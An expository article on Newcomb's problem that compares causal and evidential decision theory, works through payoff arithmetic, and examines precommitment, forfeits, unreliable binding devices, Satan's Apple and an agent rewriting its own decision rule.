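# Newcomb's problem and the argument from precommitment to updateless choice

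## What is Newcomb's problem?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the field that studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, the Predictor, a being with an excellent record of forecasting such choices, forecast what the agent would do. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to two-box. Nothing the agent does now can change what the box contains. The agent knows all this and wants only to get as much money as possible.

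William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle in 1960. Benford, who wrote several papers with Newcomb, says in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) that Newcomb invented it to test his own ideas. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first philosophical treatment of it in 1969. In his version, both boxes were opaque and the agent had enormous confidence in the Predictor. Later writers made the smaller box transparent and specified how accurate the Predictor was. Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) that the transparent box doesn't change the structure of the case. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

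The case has four possible outcomes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out as follows:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Two arguments

If the Predictor expected one-boxing, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If the Predictor expected two-boxing, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more in each case, which means that it dominates one-boxing. The agent also has no influence over which case it is in. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) states the general principle that if we prefer A to B both when X is true and when X is false, and our choice cannot causally affect X, then we should prefer A to B.

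The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal to the agent which choice would pay more. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, because taking both boxes pays a thousand more in either case. The agent can therefore work out her advice without looking at the signal, and it is hard to see why that advice should matter less if the friend doesn't exist.

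The case for one-boxing starts from the track record. Nearly everyone who took one box left with a million dollars, while most of those who took both left with a thousand. An agent who cares only about money would prefer the million, and it can apparently get it by taking only one box.

Two-boxers think this comparison is misleading. People who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. Similarly, a one-boxer who left with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who left with $1,000 would have had nothing after taking only one box. On this view, the Predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reply that the Predictor responds only to the act it expects, regardless of how the agent reasons, and that the act is up to the agent. This distinguishes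 Newcomb's problem from a case in which an eccentric pays people for having a particular decision procedure, but it doesn't answer the complaint that someone already standing in front of the boxes gives up $1,000 by taking only one.

Both sides accept that dominance reasoning needs some restriction. Consider a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is a waste of effort in either case, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing and failing as independent of whether she studies. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states in the columns are independent of the acts in the rows.

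Independence can mean two things, though, and in Newcomb's problem they come apart. The contents of the opaque box are *causally* independent of the choice, since the choice has no effect on them. They are not *probabilistically* independent of it, since anyone who learned that the agent was going to one-box would become more confident that the million was there. Schmidtz and Wright bring this out by redrawing the table:

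| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

This table has the same payoffs and story as before, but neither row is better in both columns, and the agent seems to need only the probability that the Predictor is right to decide. The earlier table is the right one if the agent should care about causal independence, but it omits something important if the agent should care about probabilistic independence.

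### Causal and evidential decision theory

Two theories of rational choice take opposite sides on this. Both have the agent maximise expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. They differ over which probabilities to use. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the difference compactly. Leaving out the term for what the agent has observed, which does no work in the standard problem, the two quantities are:

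- Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the act with the highest E[U | act].
- Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the act with the highest E[U | do(act)].

Here U is utility, which for simplicity we can equate with dollars, E is its expected value, and the bar means "given". In the evidential formula, the agent treats its own act as news. It supposes that it will perform the act, revises all its beliefs accordingly, including those about the past, and works out how much it should then expect to get. The "do" in the causal formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models and stands for an intervention. The agent supposes that something sets the act from outside, and revises only its beliefs about what the act would cause. The probabilities of earlier events stay the same. Under either theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility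 according to that theory's formula.

Suppose the Predictor is 99% accurate, in the sense that whichever act the agent performs, there is a 99% chance that the Predictor expected it. The evidential sums are:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Under EDT the agent one-boxes, and it isn't close. (A reader who goes to Yudkowsky and Soares will find $999,000 for one-boxing at this accuracy. That looks like a slip, and it makes no difference to the ranking.)

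For the causal sums, let q be the agent's probability that the million is already in the box. Since neither act would put the money there or take it away, q is the same in both lines:

- One-boxing: q × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever q is. The comparison doesn't depend on the Predictor's accuracy, so improving the Predictor cannot change the result. Some philosophers find this hard to accept in the limiting case where the Predictor is certain to be right, because the choice then looks like one simply between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the causal theorist's answer, which is that an agent who one-boxes is certain to get the million but would have done better still by taking both boxes. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb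 Problem*, likewise argued that however accurate the Predictor is, the agent should take the thousand, because doing so has no effect on whether it also gets the million.

Accuracy does matter under EDT, but surprisingly little of it is enough. Write p for the Predictor's accuracy. One-boxing has the higher evidential value when

p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000.

The agent on the right-hand side gets the thousand whether or not the Predictor is correct, so that side is (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Moving the million-dollar term to the left gives (2p − 1) × 1,000,000 > 1,000, so p > 0.5005. The two theories therefore disagree even when the Predictor is only very slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Lewis derived this threshold in a more general form, (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If an extra dollar means less to someone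 who is already rich, r is somewhat above 0.001 and the threshold rises a little.

Lewis's version also allows the Predictor to be better at spotting one kind of agent than the other. The average of two probabilities must exceed the threshold: the probability that the Predictor is right given that the agent one-boxes, and the probability that it is right given that the agent two-boxes. Both are conditional on the agent's choice. Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with observing that "right 90% of the time" might more naturally describe how often the Predictor's forecasts come true, which is a different quantity. For example, if the Predictor expects 10 of 1,000 players to one-box and 990 to two-box, and 90% of the forecasts in each group come true, then 9 players in the first group and 99 in the second one-box. Only 9 of these 108 one-boxers, about 8%, find the million.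 One-boxing still has the higher evidential value here, but it pays far less than it would if 90% of one-boxers found the million.

Because the threshold is so low, the problem doesn't require a being with superhuman powers. Lewis argued that it doesn't even require a prediction made in advance, as long as the agent cannot affect the process that determines whether the million is there. Another person in the same position can replace the Predictor. Suppose two people in separate rooms may each take $1,000, and each gets a million if and only if the *other* declines the thousand. This is a version of game theory's Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, but both do worse if both act selfishly than if neither does. If the two think alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's but doesn't influence it, so each faces a Newcomb problem.

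The strongest reason for preferring CDT comes from medical cases. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. In a toy example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer has a utility of −10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 for someone who smokes and 0.2 for someone who doesn't. EDT's formula gives smoking a value of −7 and abstaining a value of −2, so the agent should abstain, even though by assumption smoking would do it no harm and some good. Causal theorists think that one-boxing is the same error with money at stake. Under some refinements of EDT the agent smokes, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that it then also two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the evidential theorist would lose the case that made the theory attractive.

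### Acts and policies

Both formulas evaluate an *act* when the agent has to choose. One can instead evaluate a *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make, from a standpoint before the agent has observed anything. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask what the agent would have wanted to commit to doing at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time before it found itself in the problem. The best policy by this standard is *ex ante* optimal. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to one-box. Even if the Predictor is only 75% accurate, a policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000 on average and a policy of two-boxing $251,000.

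An evidential theorist would do the same sums, but the reasoning behind them need not be evidential. MacDermott and colleagues apply the "do" operator to the agent's decision rule instead of its act. The Predictor's forecast depends on the rule, so changing the rule changes the forecast and therefore the contents of the box. The calculation is causal throughout, and it still favours one-boxing.

Judging policies can also give a different answer from EDT when the agent can see what the boxes contain. In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and the Predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it expects the agent to leave the thousand behind on seeing the million there. Suppose the agent sees the million. Under CDT it takes both boxes. Under EDT it also takes both, because its act is no longer evidence about something it can already see. But leaving the thousand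 is still the better policy to have, since agents with that policy usually find the million. Updateless decision theories are based on judging policies in this way. Under these theories, an agent always carries out the policy that was best according to an earlier state of belief.

A causal theorist can agree with much of this, because the agent can still influence the forecast before the Predictor makes it. A *precommitment* is a step the agent takes now that fixes what it will do later. If the agent binds itself to one-boxing and the Predictor takes that into account, the binding causes the million to be in the box. Yudkowsky claims that all decision theories agree that committing is rational in this case. Cooper and colleagues add that if the Predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, no commitment the agent makes during its life comes early enough to have any effect. But when a commitment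 would come early enough to shape the forecast, both one-boxers and two-boxers accept that an agent who can commit to one-boxing should do so.

They disagree about what an agent should do if it made no such commitment and is now looking at the boxes. Causal theorists can concede that this agent prepared badly and still hold that the rational choice now is to take both. One-boxers think it should leave the thousand, as it would have if it had committed beforehand.

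## What does committing before the prediction gain?

An agent that reaches the boxes without having committed itself has missed a chance, and a causal theorist can put a figure on what the chance was worth. Suppose events happen in this order:

1. The agent learns the rules of the game.
2. It may bind itself to one-boxing.
3. The Predictor examines the agent, forecasts its choice, and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty.
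4. The agent takes one box or both.

Here the agent hears about the game in time to prepare, whereas in the usual telling it hears only after step 3. *Binding* is a commitment that the agent cannot revoke. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares the bound agent to an automaton, because at step 4 it carries out the earlier plan without making a decision.

### The price of a commitment

Suppose again that the Predictor is 99% accurate, and that it can read a bound agent as well as an unbound one. At step 2, a CDT agent can bind itself to one-boxing or stay free. It knows that if it stays free, it will follow CDT and take both boxes at step 4. Binding itself therefore has an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for staying free. EDT assigns the same figures to one-boxing and two-boxing at step 4, where a causal theorist rejects them. But at step 2 the Predictor hasn't looked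 yet, so binding raises the probability that the million will be in the box from 0.01 to 0.99. By CDT's own standard, the commitment is worth the difference of $979,000, and a CDT agent should pay up to that amount for it. With a Predictor of accuracy p, the commitment is worth (2p − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000. This is $499,000 at 75% accuracy and zero at 50.05%, where an EDT agent is also indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing.

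Once the Predictor has filled the box or left it empty, the same binding is worth minus $1,000 to a CDT agent, because it can no longer affect the million and it costs the agent the thousand. An agent that bound itself earlier would now pay up to $1,000 to be released. At step 2, however, it should hope that no release will be for sale, since a Predictor that foresaw the purchase would leave the box empty.

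An agent may not know whether the Predictor has already made its forecast. Let r be the probability that a commitment made now would be in time. Committing gains $979,000 with probability r and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − r, so it is worthwhile whenever r is greater than 1/980, or about 0.1%. A CDT agent should therefore commit unless it is almost certain to be too late.

Yudkowsky gives the causal theorist's argument that the CDT agent's preferences over outcomes never change, even though it may seem to change its mind between step 2 and step 4. At every step, it would rather have $1,001,000 than $1,000,000, and $1,000 than nothing. Ulysses tied himself to the mast because he knew that the Sirens' song would change what he wanted, whereas the CDT agent binds itself to influence the Predictor, and the cost to its later self is a side effect.

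Yudkowsky compares this with a two-player game from the philosopher Edward McClennen. Row moves first and can either trust Column or play safe. Column then either honours the trust or exploits Row. The payoffs, with Row's first, are:

| | Column honours | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column gets more by exploiting, whatever Row has done. Row can see this and plays safe, so each gets 2. If Column could bind itself to honouring and Row knew about it, Row would trust Column, and Column would get 3. If Column binds itself in secret, Row still plays safe and Column gets 1, its worst result. The commitment helps Column only by affecting Row's move, just as committing to one-boxing helps a CDT agent only by affecting the forecast.

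### Predictions made from birth

When the Predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, no commitment the agent makes can affect that forecast, so a CDT agent would lose $1,000 by binding itself to one-boxing. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) uses a similar case, in which the Predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. Even a CDT agent that can bind itself perfectly has no reason to do so there, so it takes both boxes and nearly always leaves with $1,000.

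An EDT agent does see a gain in committing. Binding itself to one-boxing would be good news about its genes, and therefore about the contents of the box. It values that commitment at $990,000 and a commitment to two-boxing at $11,000, even though neither would have any effect on the forecast. Cooper and colleagues accordingly find that the two theories recommend different policies here, even from a standpoint before the agent faces the boxes. (With an opaque box, the EDT agent would one-box anyway, so it wouldn't pay for the commitment unless it feared that it might waver.)

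Causal theorists often treat Newcomb's problem as having the same structure as the case of the gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky, whose own example involves chewing gum and throat abscesses, argues that the structures differ. A CDT agent that knows it will face Newcomb's problem wants to bind itself to one-boxing, but it has no reason to bind itself to avoiding gum, because it already has the gene or lacks it. This argument works if the Predictor has not yet examined the agent. If the Predictor used the agent's DNA, a CDT agent has no reason to bind itself in either case, and this particular difference disappears.

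### An agent that rewrites its own rule

An agent might replace its decision rule instead of binding itself to a single act. Yudkowsky considers an agent that can do this, such as an AI with access to its own source code. The agent expects to face Newcomb's problem and compares keeping CDT with adopting a patched rule, which is identical to CDT except that it prescribes one-boxing there. If the Predictor never errs and hasn't yet examined the agent, the agent will get $1,000,000 by adopting the patched rule and $1,000 by keeping CDT. Adopting the patched rule causes the better outcome, so CDT recommends it. Yudkowsky calls a decision rule *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent using it would prefer to have a different one.

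An agent that valued its way of reasoning for its own sake might refuse to rewrite itself and accept the loss. For an agent that wants only money, Yudkowsky leaves open whether a third rule would be better than the patched one. Such a rule exists if the agent may also meet Predictors that have already examined it.

Suppose the agent rewrites itself at noon and will play two games that afternoon. In the first game, the Predictor will scan the agent at one o'clock. In the second, the Predictor scanned it at eleven that morning, foresaw the rewrite, and worked out what the new agent would do. At noon, the CDT agent can consider each game separately:

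- An instruction to one-box in the first game is worth $979,000, because the scan at one o'clock will detect it.
- An instruction to one-box in the second game is worth minus $1,000, because nothing the agent writes at noon can change a scan made at eleven.

So the agent writes a rule to one-box in the first game and two-box in the second. The Predictor in the second game probably foresaw this too and left the opaque box empty.

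Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work, describes this kind of successor. It one-boxes if the Predictor examined the successor itself, and two-boxes if the Predictor examined the original CDT agent and inferred from it what the successor would be like. The choice depends on whether the new code influenced the Predictor's knowledge, so the successor still two-boxes if the Predictor makes its forecast at three o'clock from the scan at eleven. Any further agents the successor creates will draw the line at the same point, the moment when the original agent first wrote code, so further rewriting doesn't help. A CDT agent that rewrites itself does well against every Predictor whose information reflects the rewrite, but no better than before against the rest.

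### Evidential agents need binding too

EDT agents one-box in the standard problem without any commitment, but they don't always do so well without one. The simplest example is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In MacDermott and colleagues' statement of the rule, the Predictor fills the second box if and only if it expects the agent to one-box *upon seeing the million there*.

The last condition gives every policy a definite result, because the Predictor has to forecast only how the agent would respond to a full box. Suppose instead that the Predictor put the million in the box if it expected one-boxing. Some agents would take one box if they saw the million and both if they didn't, so either forecast would come true. Others would do the opposite, so any forecast about them would be false. Meacham, who uses this looser rule, excludes the second kind of agent from the game and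 assumes that the Predictor leaves the box empty for the first kind.

An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because its act is no longer evidence about the contents. E[U | two-box, million seen] is $1,001,000, while E[U | one-box, million seen] is $1,000,000. If it sees an empty box instead, taking both boxes yields $1,000 and taking only the empty box yields nothing. The agent therefore two-boxes whatever it sees. The Predictor expects this, so the box is usually empty.

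The agent can work all this out before it looks. Its best plan is to leave the thousand if it sees the million and to take both boxes if it doesn't. With a Predictor that is 99% accurate about the response to a full box, the plan is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Staying free is worth $11,000, as before. Binding itself to the plan therefore gains the agent $979,010, provided that it does so in time, and what counts as "in time" depends on the theory:

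| When the agent binds itself to the plan | Value under CDT | Value under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | +$979,010 | +$979,010 |
| After the prediction, before looking | −$10 | +$979,010 |
| After seeing the million | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

The $10 is the expected loss from a 1% chance of finding the million and having to leave $1,000 behind. A CDT agent must commit before the Predictor makes its forecast, whereas an EDT agent only has to commit before it looks at the boxes. Even if the Predictor based its forecast on the agent's DNA, an EDT agent standing in front of the boxes with its eyes closed would still pay to bind itself.

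In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) counts this kind of foreseeable reversal against EDT. He holds that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions, and in particular that merely learning more shouldn't change her preferences in a direction she could have predicted. In his example, a 90% accurate Predictor has put $10 or nothing in the first of two boxes, and the second holds $1. Mary enters her choice into a computer and then sees what the boxes contain. Before she looks, the expected value under EDT is $9 for taking only the first box and $2 for taking both. After she looks, taking both is worth $1 more under EDT whatever she sees, and she knew in advance that it would be.

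CDT passes this test because it values taking both boxes at $1 more than taking one, both before and after Mary sees the contents. But in this example the Predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. Before the prediction, a CDT agent can foresee a regret of its own. Yudkowsky observes that after binding itself to one-boxing, the agent will wish it could take both boxes.

An EDT agent may even want to bind itself when it isn't going to learn anything. In a case that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, the organisers of a blind trial give each subject one of two sodas with equal probability. The chocolate soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the vanilla soda produces one for vanilla. Each subject then picks an ice cream. Those who drank the chocolate soda receive $1,000,000 at the end of the trial, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives an extra $1,000.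 Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who picked chocolate had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who picked vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

With the ice cream in front of it, an EDT agent takes its choice as evidence about which soda it drank:

- Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000.
- Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000.

So the agent eats chocolate. Before it drinks the soda, however, committing to either flavour of ice cream gives it no evidence about which soda it will get. Committing to vanilla is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000, and committing to chocolate is worth $500,000. The agent would therefore pay up to $1,000 to bind itself to vanilla, because it knows it will otherwise choose chocolate. A CDT agent eats vanilla without any commitment, since the ice cream has no effect on which soda it drank.

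### The Yankees and the Red Sox

In Newcomb's Soda, the EDT agent loses only $1,000 by not binding itself, and in the transparent case a CDT agent does as badly as an EDT agent. Arntzenius devised a case in which EDT agents steadily lose money while CDT agents make money. Meacham works through the figures.

The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. Before each game, the agent bets on one of the teams:

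| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Without further information, both theories recommend betting on the Yankees every time, which should leave the agent about $7 up after ten games. But before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win its bet, though not which team will win the game.

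If the predictor says that the agent will win, a bet on the Yankees is certain to pay $1 and a bet on the Red Sox is certain to pay $2, so an EDT agent bets on the Red Sox. If the predictor says that the agent will lose, a bet on the Yankees would lose $2 and a bet on the Red Sox would lose only $1, so the agent still bets on the Red Sox. It therefore bets on the Red Sox in all ten games and should expect to win once and lose nine times, for a net loss of about $7.

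Meacham's CDT agent ignores the announcements, because they report nothing that affects the games, and finishes about $7 up. This figure holds if the agent's confidence in the Yankees stays at 90% after each announcement. But an agent that is already sure it will bet on the Yankees, and then hears that it will lose, can infer that the Red Sox will win, and CDT would then favour switching. The result for EDT doesn't depend on the agent's confidence staying at 90%, since betting on the Red Sox has the higher evidential value after either announcement.

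The EDT agent can avoid the loss by committing to bet on the Yankees before it hears any announcements. The commitment is worth $1.40 a game, or $14 over the series. The agent would pay the same amount for earplugs, because without the announcements it would bet on the Yankees anyway. The commitment works by preventing the agent from acting on the announcements, whereas a CDT agent's commitment to one-boxing has to influence the predictor's decision about what to put in a box.

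Meacham points out that the ability to bind oneself therefore rescues EDT agents both here and in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but does not help a CDT agent if the Predictor made its prediction before the agent was born.

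## How is the inability to break a commitment modelled?

All the figures in the last section for the value of binding depend on the bound agent taking one box at step 4. But an agent that wants only money can gain $1,000 there by *defecting*, or departing from the act it committed to. In some accounts it doesn't defect because it no longer has the option, and in others because the penalty would be too large. Some philosophers hold that it could defect without penalty and rationally declines to. The accounts also differ on whether the later self still chooses anything.

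### Giving up an option

The idea that an agent can gain by giving up options is a little older than Newcomb's problem. The economist Thomas Schelling, who applied it to bargaining, recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that it came to him in graduate school. A bargainer who is free to give way will be pressured to do so, and can gain by making that impossible, which leaves the other side to decide whether to concede. The Predictor isn't an adversary, but it too responds to what it expects the agent to do, so the agent can gain by ruling out two-boxing.

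Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who gives extra weight to whatever is close at hand. Suppose he counts today's pleasures in full and those of any later day at half. On Monday, a pleasure of 10 units due on Tuesday counts for 5 and one of 15 units due on Wednesday counts for 7.5, so he plans to skip the first and wait for the second. On Tuesday, the first counts for 10 and the second still counts for 7.5, so he abandons the plan. Strotz showed that a person avoids such reversals only if he discounts the future at a constant rate. Anyone else may gain by putting the earlier pleasure out of reach in advance. Strotz wrote, "Inability to default is the force of the precommitment." He chose to receive his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

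Strotz thought that people don't precommit more often mainly because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, which gives them reason to keep their options open. The agent in Newcomb's problem has no such reason, since its tastes will stay the same and it knows what the boxes will offer.

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) treat binding as removing all of an agent's later options, so an agent that has bound itself cannot reconsider and has no further decisions to make. In Newcomb's problem, this moves the whole choice to step 2, where the agent can bind itself to one-boxing, bind itself to two-boxing, or stay unbound. Meacham adds that allowing binding changes the decision problem, because it gives the agent acts that the original did not offer.

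In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz thinks that no agent can rationally *decide* to one-box at step 4, but that a rational agent may end up one-boxing there as an automaton, because of what it did earlier. A causal theorist can accept this without changing CDT, because CDT assesses decisions and an agent that has bound itself no longer makes one. For the same reason, the bound agent's behaviour doesn't show what a free agent in front of the boxes should choose.

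### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius and colleagues' main example of the value of binding has no predictor. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within a couple of minutes. Eve can keep whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the second is a quarter, and so on. Each piece is worth as much to Eve as its share of the apple, and losing Eden is worth −10.

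Suppose Eve believes that her choice about one piece has no influence on her choices about the others. Consider the third piece, which is worth 1/8. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will lose Eden whether or not she takes this one. If she is going to take only finitely many, taking one more won't make her lose Eden. Taking the third piece is better by 1/8 in either case. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so under CDT she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas she would have had 0 if she had refused them all.

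If Eve can bind herself at the first offer, she can take the first piece, leave it, or bind herself to taking the first n pieces and no others. That last plan is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so ten pieces are worth about 0.999. There is no best number, because one more is always slightly better, but any of these plans is far better than taking everything.

Binding here turns a long series of choices into a single choice. If Satan had asked Eve to choose all her pieces at once, his argument would have failed. Adding any piece improves any selection from the others, yet taking every piece is much worse than taking none. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that in infinite cases, rationality doesn't require an agent to choose the dominant option in each part of a larger decision. This doesn't help an Eve who has to choose piece by piece and cannot bind herself, because she never faces the larger decision.

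Resolving to stop after a million pieces doesn't help Eve either. Once she has taken a million, she is free to reconsider, and the next piece still improves her position. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece and concerned only with her good. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Eve is in the same position if she cannot influence her later choices.

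Even if she cannot bind herself, she may have some influence over her later choices, and binding is the extreme case of this influence. If she believes that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse it.

Arntzenius and colleagues regard Eve as rational throughout and blame her loss on her inability to bind herself. Meacham rejects this defence of standard decision theory. In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014), Bartha, Barker and Hájek point out that her position is odd, because someone could exploit her repeatedly, as if she had circular preferences, although there is no obvious defect in what she wants.

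### Making defection expensive

Strotz also allowed for a milder kind of precommitment, in which a person arranges a penalty for his later self. Suppose that at step 2 the agent signs a contract to forfeit $1,500 if it takes both boxes. Both acts remain possible at step 4, with these payoffs:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
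| Agent takes both boxes and pays the forfeit | $999,500 | −$500 |

One-boxing now pays $500 more in each column, so dominance reasoning supports one-boxing instead of two-boxing. With a forfeit of F dollars, two-boxing pays $1,000 − F more than one-boxing whether the box is full or empty, so a CDT agent one-boxes whenever F is greater than 1,000.

On this model, the later self is an ordinary CDT agent that chooses one box to avoid losing $500. Its reasoning doesn't involve the million, which mattered at step 2, when the agent signed the contract because the Predictor would foresee its effect. For an agent facing a 99% accurate Predictor, signing is worth $979,000, the same as binding, and the agent never has to pay the forfeit.

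A forfeit is less secure than a removed option, however, because it has to outweigh whatever the agent could gain by defecting. Suppose someone offers at step 4 to release the agent from the contract for $400. The agent will pay, take both boxes, and come out $600 ahead. If the agent thinks there is only a 60% chance that anyone will collect the forfeit, the expected penalty is $900, which is too small to stop it from two-boxing. The forfeit would have to exceed about $1,667. A $1,500 forfeit would also fail if the transparent box held $2,000. The Predictor could foresee any of these defections and leave the opaque box empty.

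The terms of the contract also matter in the transparent version of the problem. If the forfeit applies whatever the agent sees, an agent that sees an empty box will leave the thousand behind, because taking it would lose $500 overall. If the contract applies only when the million is visible, the agent can take the thousand when the box is empty. This raises the expected payoff from $990,000 to $990,010, the value of the best plan for this version.

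### A device that may fail

Few ways of committing oneself are certain to work. Suppose that the agent has a device that makes it take one box with probability q. The device could be a mechanical restraint, or something like a trained habit of keeping promises. If it fails, the agent is free at step 4 and takes both boxes, as it would have done without the device. Suppose also that the Predictor is 99% accurate about the agent's *final act*, so that it foresees the device's failures as well as its successes. Then:

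- With probability q the device holds, and the agent can expect $990,000.
- With probability 1 − q it fails, and the agent can expect $11,000.

The expected payoff is therefore

$990,000q + $11,000(1 − q) = $11,000 + $979,000q.

Each additional percentage point of reliability adds $9,790 to the agent's expected payoff. A device that works only one time in ten therefore adds $97,900, so a CDT agent should be willing to pay a lot for an unreliable device if nothing better is available.

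In Satan's Apple, binding helps Eve only if it is extremely robust, an observation that Arntzenius and colleagues credit to the philosopher Jamie Dreier. Suppose that she binds herself to refusing every later piece, but at each offer there is an independent one-in-ten-million chance that she takes the piece anyway. Over infinitely many offers, the probability that she takes infinitely many pieces is 1. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has only one act to secure, so a small chance of failure reduces the expected gain only slightly.

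The formula also depends on what the Predictor can detect. Suppose that the Predictor sees only whether the agent has installed the device, and that if the agent has, there is a 99% chance of the million being in the box whether or not the device will hold. The agent can then expect $990,000 from the opaque box, plus the thousand if the device fails, which comes to $990,000 + $1,000(1 − q). The two kinds of Predictor reward very different devices:

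| Probability that the device holds | Predictor is 99% accurate about the final act | Predictor sees only the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11,000 | $991,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $990,500 |
| 0.9 | $892,100 | $990,100 |
| 1 | $990,000 | $990,000 |

Against the Predictor in the right-hand column, the best device is one that looks firm and always fails. If all the players had such devices, this Predictor would be wrong about 99% of them, so it isn't the Predictor of Newcomb's problem, which has an excellent record of forecasting what agents actually do.

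A third kind of Predictor might know how reliable the device is but not when it will fail. If it always forecasts the more likely act, an agent whose device holds 51% of the time will always find the million and will also take the thousand 49% of the time, for an average of $1,000,490. But the Predictor is then right about such agents only 51% of the time. It could be 99% accurate only about agents whose devices hold at least 99% of the time or at most 1% of the time. The agent gains from its device's failures only to the extent that the Predictor doesn't foresee them.

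Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, concede that the best strategy would be to convince the Predictor that one will take one box and then take both. They reply that the Predictor is rarely fooled, even by players who have fooled themselves. They imagine a player who persuades herself that she will one-box. When she reaches the boxes, she reasons that since she was convinced, the Predictor must have been too, so the million must be there and she can safely take both. But there were signs that she would change her mind, and the Predictor noticed them and left the box empty.

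If the commitment device is unreliable, the later self is an automaton when the device works and makes a free choice only when it fails.

### Setting the act or setting the rule

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem as a graph in which the agent's decision rule is a variable in its own right, separate from its act. Two chains of influence lead from the rule to the payoff:

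- decision rule → act → payoff
- decision rule → Predictor's method of forecasting → forecast → payoff

There is no arrow between the act and the forecast in either direction. They usually agree because both depend on the decision rule.

In the graph, the supposition that the agent takes one box can be modelled by applying the "do" operator to either the act or the decision rule. Setting the act cuts the arrow that leads to it from the rule, as if a bystander seized the agent's hand at step 4 and moved it to the opaque box. The act is then no longer evidence about the agent's rule or the forecast. If the probability of the million was 0.5 beforehand, it remains 0.5, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Setting the rule leaves both chains intact, so the change passes along both. A rule of one-boxing is then worth $990,000 and a rule of two-boxing $11,000.

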